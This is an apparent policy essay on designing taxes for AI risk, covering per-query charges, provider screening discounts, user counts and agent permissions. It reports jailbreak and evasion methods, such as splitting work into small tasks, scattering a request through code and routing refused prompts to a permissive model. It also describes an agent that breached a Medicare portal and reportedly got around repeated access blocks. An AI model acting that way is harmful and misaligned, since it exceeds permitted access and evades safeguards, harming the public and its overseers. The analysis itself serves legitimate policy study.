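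Suppose a share p of all queries each do h dollars of harm to outsiders, and the rest do none. Suppose also that all users respond equally to price, so a tax cuts harmful and harmless queries by the same percentage. Diamond's formula for the best uniform charge then gives

t* = p × h

The loss formula from the same section shows how much this charge helps. Let s be the total number of queries that users give up for each dollar of tax. Then p × s of those queries are harmful.

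1. With no tax, the rate on harmful queries is too low by h, and the loss is ½ × p × s × h². A perfectly targeted charge (h on each harmful query, nothing on the others) removes all of it.
2. With the uniform charge, the rate on harmful queries is too low by (1 − p) × h and the rate on harmless ones is too high by p × h. The two losses add up to ½ × p × s × h² × (1 − p).
3. The uniform charge has therefore removed only a share p of the original loss.

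If one query in 100 does $1 of harm, the best uniform charge is one cent per query, and it achieves 1% of what a targeted charge would. If only one query in a million does $1 of harm, the best uniform charge is $0.000001 per query, or one cent a year for someone who sends 10,000 queries annually, and it achieves a millionth of what a targeted charge would.

This result assumes that demand falls linearly up to a charge of h, which is plausible when h is $1 but not when it is $10,000. Suppose one query in a million does $10,000 of harm, and all users, including attackers, cut their use by 10% for each cent of tax and stop altogether at ten cents. The best uniform charge is again one cent. For every million queries, it prevents $1,000 of harm and costs users about $500 in lost use, a net gain of $500. A targeted charge would prevent the full $10,000. The uniform charge achieves only 5% of the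 possible gain, but that is still far more than a millionth. The dilution argument therefore requires attackers to be harder to deter than other users, as well as rare.

### What an attacker would pay

If one query in 100 does $1 of harm, the best uniform charge drops from one cent to about a tenth of a cent when harmful users cut back only a tenth as much as others for each dollar of tax. Its share of the possible gain drops from 1% to about 0.1%. If harmful users don't cut back at all, the best uniform charge is zero.

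Serious criminals are probably close to that extreme. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking hackers stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. If a campaign like that used a billion tokens, a charge of $2 per million would cost the hackers $2,000, or roughly 0.1% of the amount they wanted. The charge would have to be $1,500 per million tokens to cancel out even the lower amount, which is almost 40 times what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output.

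Some attackers would not pay the tax. Customers' software identifies itself to a model with an API key, which works like a password, and thieves collect them from public code and hacked companies. A hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, the tax would have been billed to the owners of the stolen keys. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts, so there was no price for a tax to raise.

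### How rare severe misuse is

No AI company appears to publish the share of its queries that do serious harm. The available data are counts of banned accounts, case studies and the rates at which automated filters block traffic.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). Severe misuse can't explain most of these bans, because the latest counts also include people who broke the company's terms or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study, so the true number is higher. OpenAI had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks since February 2024, according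 to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search started from suspicious users. Some could also have helped a weapons programme.

The refusal rates of AI filters give a rough upper limit on how common one kind of misuse is. These filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that the company's classifier refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which suggests that nearly all the refusals were false alarms. If so,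 the misuse the classifier caught was much rarer than one query in 2,000.

If one query in a million were dangerous and the classifier caught every one, it would still refuse about 500 harmless queries for each dangerous one. A charge on flagged queries alone would be about 2,000 times better targeted than a charge on all queries. But a provider that can flag a query can also refuse to answer it, and refusal works regardless of how much an attacker can pay.

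Flag rates also depend on how cautious the company is. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. The number of people trying to make bioweapons had presumably not changed. Weeks later the company also relaxed its cybersecurity filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session.

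Models usually refuse dangerous requests, so dangerous answers can be rare even when those requests are common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to draw out a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, which let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested. A model can therefore look safe in a small trial but still give dangerous help when it handles billions of requests. This is a reason to tax volume, but it doesn't help decide which users should pay.

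All these counts leave out undetected misuse. Suppose one in 100,000 queries is harmful and companies detect only a tenth of the harmful ones. The right uniform charge is then ten times what the detected cases imply, but it still achieves only 0.001% of the possible gain under the straight-line formula. Undetected misuse can therefore change the right rate a lot while barely affecting the dilution argument.

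A worse problem is that undetected misuse may look quite different from the misuse in the reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company may then see only a stage that looks innocent.

### Misuse that needs volume

The dilution argument is much weaker for fraud. According to Anthropic, a China-based studio used Claude over two weeks in April 2026 to send about 2.36 million messages from fake profiles on its dating apps. More than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the scheme.

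Here the harm does grow with the number of messages. If each message used 2,000 tokens, a charge of $2 per million tokens would come to 0.4 cents per message, or about $9,400 in total and 38 cents per target. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message would lose money, but a romance scam that takes several dollars from each target would still be profitable.

Harmful use may also be fairly common among scam-related queries. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. On that ratio, scammers would account for at least a quarter of this use, far more than one in a million. But a uniform charge can't be confined to scam-related queries, and even among those, most of the people paying it would be checking whether someone was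 trying to cheat them.

The largest volumes in Anthropic's report come from rival companies that Anthropic accuses of secretly distilling Claude into their own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but it also gives the safety reason that the copy can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. At 5,000 tokens an exchange, a charge of $2 per million tokens would have added about $1.5 million to the cost, which is unlikely to deter a company of Alibaba's size.

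High volume doesn't guarantee much harm, either. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence campaigns that also drew little response.

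Some hacking takes long, expensive runs, and a token tax would at least raise their cost. Chinese-speaking operators had Claude search the software of network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In biology, running time and danger can be only loosely connected. A customer of an unauthorised reseller needed only about an hour with Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with much weaker models over several weeks and got mostly clerical help. The bird flu researcher would probably have paid far more under a token tax. Anthropic doesn't claim that either scientist meant harm.

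Harm can also be spread over many innocent-looking queries. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotes and draft tender documents. These are routine office tasks, but together they helped get European-made goods to Russian customers despite export controls. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets split its programming across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project.

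A uniform charge works only slightly better when the harm is spread over many queries. Suppose a project makes 10,000 queries that each do $1 of harm, out of a billion queries in total. The harmful share is one in 100,000, so the uniform charge achieves 0.001% of the possible gain. Spreading the harm hurts targeted filtering far more than it helps the uniform charge, because a filter that checks one query at a time would block none of them. Catching the misuse requires reviewing the whole account, or several accounts together.

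### Charging the provider for weak screening

Supporters of a usage tax can answer the dilution argument by aiming the tax at providers instead of attackers. An attacker may ignore a charge of one cent per query, but a provider that pays it on a billion queries will not. The provider can also reduce the harm per query without serving fewer queries, so the government would lower the provider's tax rate as its screening improves.

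Suppose a provider answers a billion queries a year and misuse is expected to do $10 million of harm, so the charge is one cent per query. Better screening would cost $1 million and prevent 80% of the harm. With a flat charge, the provider's bill stays at $10 million whether it buys the screening or not. If the rate falls in line with the harm, to 0.2 cents, the bill drops to $2 million, and the provider spends $1 million to save $8 million. This works even if only one query in a million is harmful, and the tax office doesn't need to identify the harmful queries.

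Screening can be cheap enough to be practical. Anthropic says its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs, while the newer version adds about 1%. In the bird flu case, classifiers blocked that kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones. The researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with them but got much less help.

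To set the rate, a regulator would have to estimate how much harm gets past each provider's screening. The obvious method is to attack every provider's models with the same secret tests. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the newer system over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. But a good score on known attacks may not last. The first classifiers also did well, until testers learned to scatter a harmful request through computer code and have the model reassemble it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent once the developer split the work into small tasks. The tests would therefore need to include long projects as well as single questions.

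The number of banned accounts would be a bad basis for the tax rate. Providers would have a reason to stop looking for misuse if the tax rose with the number of bans, and a reason to ban innocent customers if it fell as bans increased. Anthropic already reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

A discount for blocking misuse can also encourage a provider to block too much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Competition limits this somewhat. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Still, the regulator should reduce the discount when a provider wrongly refuses questions, because chemists would otherwise lose help with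 legitimate work.

Good screening at one company can send attackers to another. One platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some were working on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic found that the platform's developer had built a system to pass prompts that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. If the competitor's model answers, the first provider's screening has prevented less harm than its test score suggests. The tax has to cover the permissive provider too, and some models have no provider to charge because people run them on their own machines.

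Screening whole projects also requires records. The same platform used a service that kept no customer data, so Anthropic could not see the work of the platform's users. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology tools requires some data retention and identity checks. A tax discount for thorough screening would push providers to keep more of their customers' conversations, including those of the vast majority who have done nothing wrong.

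One reader of Mowshowitz's post on AI taxes commented that liability law is more likely than a tax to reduce AI risks. If courts made providers pay for the damage their models helped cause, nobody would have to score the providers' screening in advance. But victims would have to trace the damage to a particular model, which is hard when an attacker has used several under stolen names.

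## Number of users as the base

A charge on users would avoid some of the problems with a charge on tokens. A Tamil speaker would count the same as an English speaker, hidden reasoning wouldn't affect the bill, and a provider couldn't pay less by redesigning its tokeniser. But the government would still have to decide who counts as a user.

### Four ways to count

A model's reach can mean at least four things:

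- **Registered accounts** are all the accounts that people have opened, including the ones they have forgotten.
- **Monthly active users** are the people who used the service at least once in a given month.
- **Business customers** are the firms that buy access, however many staff they have.
- **People reached through another firm's product** deal with the model without having an account, like a bank's customers who talk to an agent that the bank rents.

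Suppose the 2,000 businesses in the three-system example have 60,000 staff accounts with the agent service, 40,000 of them active each month, and use the agents to deal with 20 million customers. The chatbot has 120 million accounts and 50 million active users. The last column shows what the agent service would owe if the government divided a $1 billion charge according to each count.

| Count | Chatbot | Agent service | Agent service's share |
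|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 120 million | 60,000 | $0.5m |
| Monthly active users | 50 million | 40,000 | $0.8m |
| Business customers | None | 2,000 | $1,000m |
| Active users plus people reached through another firm's product | 50 million | 20.04 million | $286m |

The agent service causes $400m of expected harm. The last count produces the tax closest to that amount, but only because of the figures chosen here. If the businesses had 2 million customers instead of 20 million, the agent service would owe about $39m. The in-house research model causes $500m of harm and owes nothing under any of the four counts.

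User counts for real services vary too. The social network X reported 59.8 million logged-in users in the EU, or 100.9 million with logged-out guests, in its *AMARS in the EU*. OpenAI reported about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, according to PYMNTS, but that figure excludes people who used ChatGPT only for other things. One person may also use several devices. An annex to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Prighter reproduces, makes companies responsible for not counting such people twice.

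### Why more users might mean more danger

One argument for taxing a model by its number of users is that a larger user base contains more people who would misuse it. If one person in a million would use it for serious harm, a service with 100,000 users has about a 10% chance of having at least one such user, while a service with 50 million probably has about 50. But this assumes attackers sign up at random. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a capable model even if few other people use it, so the 50-millionth user is probably less dangerous than the average early one.

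Shared flaws are a better argument for taxing by number of users. If a model tends to write the same security hole into its code, a hacker who finds the hole can attack every company that used the code. The damage grows with the number of companies affected, and much of it falls on their customers.

A model with more users also has more influence. A chatbot that slants its political answers matters little with 10,000 users but could swing an election with 50 million. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) used similar reasoning about online platforms, justifying stricter rules for the largest services partly by their "reach and systemic impact on the public debate". Dependence on a model also makes loss of control worse, because a government will hesitate to shut down a misbehaving model that hospitals and banks can't work without.

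### What a head count misses

In the three-system example, each chatbot user does $2 of expected harm a year and each business that rents agents does $200,000. A uniform charge of $20 per customer would be ten times too high for the chatbot user and 10,000 times too low for the business. The charge would also give the business no reason to be careful, since the business would pay the same $20 whether it ran one agent or a thousand.

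A dangerous model may have very few users. A tool that helps 300 laboratories redesign viruses could do far more harm than a homework app with 30 million users, but under a tax of $20 per user, the tool's developer would owe $6,000.

The charge would also discourage wide access. If someone asks a free chatbot ten questions a year, a $20 annual charge comes to $2 a question, and the provider would probably close the account. For a customer who pays $200 a month to run agents all day, the same charge adds less than 1% to the bill. The provider could therefore lose millions of its most harmless users while keeping nearly all the dangerous ones.

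### Laws that count users to assign duties

These problems matter less when a law uses reach only to decide which companies must follow extra rules. Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists seven criteria for judging whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models the Act already treats as posing systemic risk. One is a high impact on the EU market due to reach, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold, and a third covers the model's autonomy and tools.

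The presumption concerns only market impact, so a model with 10,000 business users doesn't automatically count as a systemic risk. The figure is still awkward, because the agent service in the example, with 2,000 businesses, falls well short of it despite doing four times as much harm as the chatbot.

A US bill, H.R. 8094, treats reach as one of several alternative triggers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Beyer introduced in March 2026, a company would have to disclose information about its model's training data, risks and test results if the model met any one of these conditions:

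- It performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health or certain other interests, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including users of other organisations that run on it.
- It has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if users typically download it.
- Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

This is a better use of reach than a tax would be. The first condition can cover a dangerous model with few users, while the second covers a widely used model that nobody thought dangerous. The agent service would probably meet the second condition too, because its businesses have 20 million customers. But the bill is about transparency and doesn't charge anyone for users. The same duties would apply to a model with 11 million users as to one with a billion.

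### Europe's fee on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, does include a charge that depends on the number of users. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can come under the Commission's direct supervision, and their providers pay an annual fee to cover its costs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides those costs roughly as follows:

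basic fee = C × (U × T) / (the sum of U × T for all the services)

C is the estimated cost of supervision in the coming year, T is the share of the year the service is supervised, and U is a coefficient that rises with the number of users. In an annex, the European Commission (2023) set U at 1 for 45 to 54.9 million users, 1.2 for 55 to 64.9 million, and 2 for 95 to 104.9 million. Including guests would therefore raise X's coefficient from 1.2 to 2 and its basic fee by nearly two thirds.

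The fee can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year. The other providers cover whatever the cap leaves unpaid. Suppose supervision costs €6m and three services have coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, so their basic fees are €1m, €2m and €3m. If the largest service's owner makes a loss, it pays nothing. The other two then pay €2m and €4m, if their own caps allow it. Meta complained about this shifting of fees when it challenged its own, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024).

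A cap linked to profit may be reasonable for an oversight fee, but it would be a serious mistake in a risk tax, because a developer losing money would pay nothing however dangerous its model was.

The DSA fee is also far too small to change what platforms do. The European Commission charged about €54.8m in 2025, when it supervised 24 services, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). If each service had at least 45 million users, that is at most about five cents per user a year.

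Even this small charge has led to years of litigation over how to count users. The platforms' own figures were hard to compare, so the Commission used estimates from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council can block, because the count is an essential part of the fee. The Commission had only attached the method to each company's bill. The court didn't object to outside data or to using one method for every platform, reasoning that the fee depends on each service's number of users relative to the others.

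The judges kept the fees in force for now. The Commission has up to 12 months to replace the decisions once the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The judgments aren't final yet because the Commission appealed. Its March 2026 report listed both appeals and nine other pending challenges to the fees, from companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando. In August, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that smaller services still could not be sure whether they had crossed the 45-million-user threshold.

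According to DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the General Court accepted user numbers as a criterion for stricter supervision in a case that Zalando brought, although it seemed to recognise that some platforms are riskier than others. User numbers are good enough for choosing which platforms to supervise, but a risk tax would have to reflect those differences in risk.

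### Chicago's tax per user

Since January 2026, Chicago has taxed social media businesses that collect data on more than 100,000 Chicago consumers, charging 50 cents a month for each consumer above that number, according to Reed Smith's *NetChoice is first to challenge Chicago’s Social Media Amusement Tax* (2026). That is $6 a year, roughly a hundred times the maximum average DSA fee per user. Mayor Brandon Johnson wants the money for services such as mental health clinics, so the tax is mainly meant to raise revenue.

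NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in March 2026. It argues that the tax conflicts with federal law and violates free speech. It also argues that if other places copied the tax, several of them could charge for the same user, according to Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Rolls Out Social Media Amusement Tax*. A national AI tax would avoid this overlap within one country but not between countries. In June the lawsuit was still at an early stage, and the city was not yet counting the revenue towards its budget, according to Beecher Local's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026).

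A national AI tax with the same rate and exemption would charge the chatbot in the example about $299m a year, three times the harm it does. The agent service has only 40,000 active users, so it would pay nothing.

### Trying a model on a few users first

The first users of a model can also provide information about its dangers. In the model of regulation by Guerreiro and colleagues, each user of an algorithm does the same amount of harm to the rest of the population, but nobody knows the amount in advance. A trial may reveal it:

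chance of learning = (n / k)^a

Here n is the number of people in the trial, k is the number needed to be certain of revealing the harm, and a determines how quickly the chance rises with n. If k is 1 million and a is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and one with 250,000 people has a 50% chance.

Suppose an AI tutor has 1 million potential users and is worth $100 a year to each. It is equally likely to cause other people no harm or $300 of harm per user, so the expected harm is $150 per user. Releasing it to everyone at once would cost society $50m on average in the first year, but banning it might give up a harmless product. If a trial and the full release would each last one year, the best trial has 250,000 users.

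The developer puts the chance of harm at only 10%. The regulator's options then work out as follows:

1. If the government bills the developer for actual damage, the developer expects to pay $30 per user and releases the tutor to everyone immediately.
2. If the government charges $150 per user in advance, based on its own estimate, the developer chooses a trial. But it wants 810,000 users, because it is confident that the results will be good.
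3. A charge of $190 would reduce the trial to 250,000 users. To find that rate, though, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. With the same charge, a developer who put the chance of harm at 30% would choose only about 151,000 users.
4. A cap of 250,000 users works for both developers, because without a tax each would want a larger trial.

Asking developers what they believe doesn't solve the problem, because they would pay less by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a more complicated tax could achieve the same result as the cap by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose a different number of users; such a tax would effectively be a cap. In their model, an ordinary tax works once a trial has revealed the harm, but it is either zero or high enough to make the developer withdraw the product.

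The model assumes that the developer can fully withdraw the algorithm after the trial. That is plausible for an AI tutor that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one person in a million is dangerous, a trial with 250,000 randomly chosen users has only a 22% chance of including at least one such person, who may behave well until the full release.

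### Limiting reach instead of taxing it

For a new model, a temporary limit on users seems better than a charge per user. A limit works even if the developer doesn't believe in the danger, and it gives the regulator time to find shared flaws before many people depend on the model. A limit is least useful against a determined attacker, who needs only one account.

A limit shuts people out completely, whereas a tax only makes access more expensive. A limit would also benefit established companies if regulators applied it to new models but not older ones. It therefore needs an end date or a clear test for lifting it.

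A developer with only 250,000 places to sell would also tend to sell them to the customers who pay most. Many of these customers would be businesses that want agents to work unsupervised, so the trial could have few users and still be very dangerous. The regulator would have to limit what the agents may do as well as how many people can use them.

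## Granted autonomy as the base

A government could also charge more for agents with more granted autonomy, meaning more freedom to act without human approval. Unlike a charge on tokens or users, this could distinguish an agent that drafts a bank transfer for a clerk from one that sends the transfer itself. But the tax office would have to read settings and logs instead of just counting tokens or users.

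### What an agent can do, may do and does

Suppose a hotel-booking company has a refund agent that can send refunds of any size, but the company lets it send only refunds of up to $500 each without asking a person. In March it sends 900 refunds, the largest for $140. The agent's ability to send refunds of any size is its potential autonomy, the $500 limit is part of its granted autonomy, and the 900 refunds are its exercised autonomy.

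A tax on potential autonomy would be a tax on capability, so the company could lower its bill only by using a weaker model. A tax on exercised autonomy would not cover the risk that a swindler later talks the agent into issuing $500 refunds. Granted autonomy is a more promising base because the company can change it in a few minutes, before anything goes wrong.

People may give a model far less autonomy than it can handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 99.9% of turns (stretches of work without stopping) by the company's coding agent lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the five hours are a person's working time, not the model's, but still concludes that people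 give models less freedom than the models could handle.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They treat access to tools separately and call it agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. It is harmless however long it runs, so a risk tax has to consider both autonomy and agency.

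### The parts of a permission

An auditor would have to break granted autonomy into parts that a company's records can show. The booking company has two agents that run on the same model and use the same number of tokens:

| | Research assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | Searches the company's help pages | Has passwords to the live booking system and a payment account |
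| Power to spend or delete | None | Refunds of up to $500 each, deletion of bookings |
| Approval by a person | Not needed | Not needed |
| Longest run | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Other agents it can start | None | 20 |

Both agents work without approval for up to eight hours, so a scale that considered only supervision would rank them equally.

Spending power matters less to a risk tax than it seems, because if the operations agent wastes the company's own money, nobody outside the company suffers. But money would help an agent that had escaped its operators, because it could rent computers to run on. The ability to start other agents increases the effect of every other power. Twenty helpers do 20 hours of work in an hour, and a person watching the first agent may never see them.

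Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent can leak guests' passport details only if it can both read them and send information outside the company. Ten separate permissions that are each on or off give 1,024 combinations, too many for a regulator to sensibly study one by one.

### Scales for ranking agents

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents into risk tiers, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for remote work under the sea. For AI agents it uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the user's role:

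1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

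Feng and colleagues show how one agent, with the same model and tools, could handle the same research request at all five levels of autonomy, which supports their claim that developers choose the level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the autonomy levels in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues correlate with how general the AI is. The two views are compatible because a better model makes a higher level practical, but developers can still choose a lower one.

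Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. To find the level, testers would first run the agent with no help. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded. For a tax, the test would have to use the agent's real permission settings, because otherwise it would mostly measure potential autonomy, which is what the agent can manage alone.

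Researchers can assess an agent's autonomy by reading its code, which is cheaper and safer than running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for making agents. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five things: what actions it could take, what environment it ran in, how its agents interacted, when it consulted a person, and how well people could see what it was doing.

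Eight of the ten applications could run any code. In seven, the agents doing the work never had to consult a person. The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. This low agreement is a serious weakness because a permission charge would depend heavily on which actions an agent can take.

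### What people permit in practice

Anthropic's study covers agents in actual use in late 2025 and early 2026. It drew on two sources:

- A sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one agent's session.
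- Sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Here the researchers could follow the work from start to finish, but nearly all of it was programming.

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

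Users also loosened the controls as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. Newer users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

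On the API, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws.

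Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are rough, but they show why a tax on autonomy alone would charge some low-risk agents more than riskier ones.

### The case for charging on permissions

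The argument for this base has three steps:

1. An AI system that acts against its operators' intentions can do serious harm only if it has some power to act.
2. The business that deploys an agent chooses which powers it has.
3. A charge on those powers therefore falls on someone who can reduce the danger, and that business will withdraw the powers it doesn't need.

An agent needs some way to affect the world, but it may not need to be granted permission. For example, it can write a program that an engineer installs without reading, or persuade someone to do what it can't do itself. It can also exploit a security flaw to gain powers that nobody gave it.

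A tax on granted autonomy doesn't work against misuse when the attacker only needs advice. The customer who drafted a grant application for orthopoxvirus research in about an hour used a model that needed no access to bank accounts or passwords, so a charge based on permissions would have been close to zero. Attackers who do use agents will give them every power they can and won't report it to the tax authority. Granted autonomy is therefore a candidate tax base for loss-of-control risk and accidents, but a poor one for deliberate misuse.

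The business doesn't fully control the permissions either. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works. In Cihon and colleagues' sample, most applications kept the toolkit's default settings for human oversight, so the toolkit's developers had in effect made many of those choices. A charge on the business would still give it a reason to check the defaults.

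Permissions can also change after an assessment. An inspector who visited a company in its first month with Claude Code and returned a year later might find that the share of sessions without manual approval had doubled, even though the company had bought nothing new. Feng and colleagues would cancel a certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Administering a tax would require going further and recording every change in the settings.

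Approval is the weakest point of a tax based on autonomy. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will click "yes" without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions through. They also point out that an agent that needs only one easy click to act may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. A tax discount for having an approval step would then reward companies for employing people to approve actions without reviewing them.

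Anthropic similarly argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but its figures on interruptions support the argument. A tax should reward a company for being able to stop its agents in time, though that ability is much harder to verify than the presence of an approval button.

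### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how these measures can miss a dangerous agent. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records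 or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and says it happened during "internal training and evaluation". The company found it only in a later review of billions of runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

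| Possible measure | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The same figure as for every other run of that model |
| Tokens | One run among billions |
| Outside users | None |
| Permissions listed for the task | Research using public websites |
| What the agent could technically reach | Government servers on the open internet, without the usual safeguards |
| Log of blocked attempts | Repeated efforts to get past access controls |

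Only the last two rows would have distinguished this run from a harmless research task. A permission charge based on the job description would have been about the same for this agent as for the booking company's research assistant. A charge based on technical access would have given the agent a higher weight, but probably the same one as thousands of other agents with a web connection. The log would have been the most specific evidence, but somebody would have had to read it promptly.

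The share of irreversible actions would have been little help, because reading a file and creating a test file look easy to undo, even though nobody can undo a leak of private data once it has spread. A list of passwords would not have helped either, since the agent used none.

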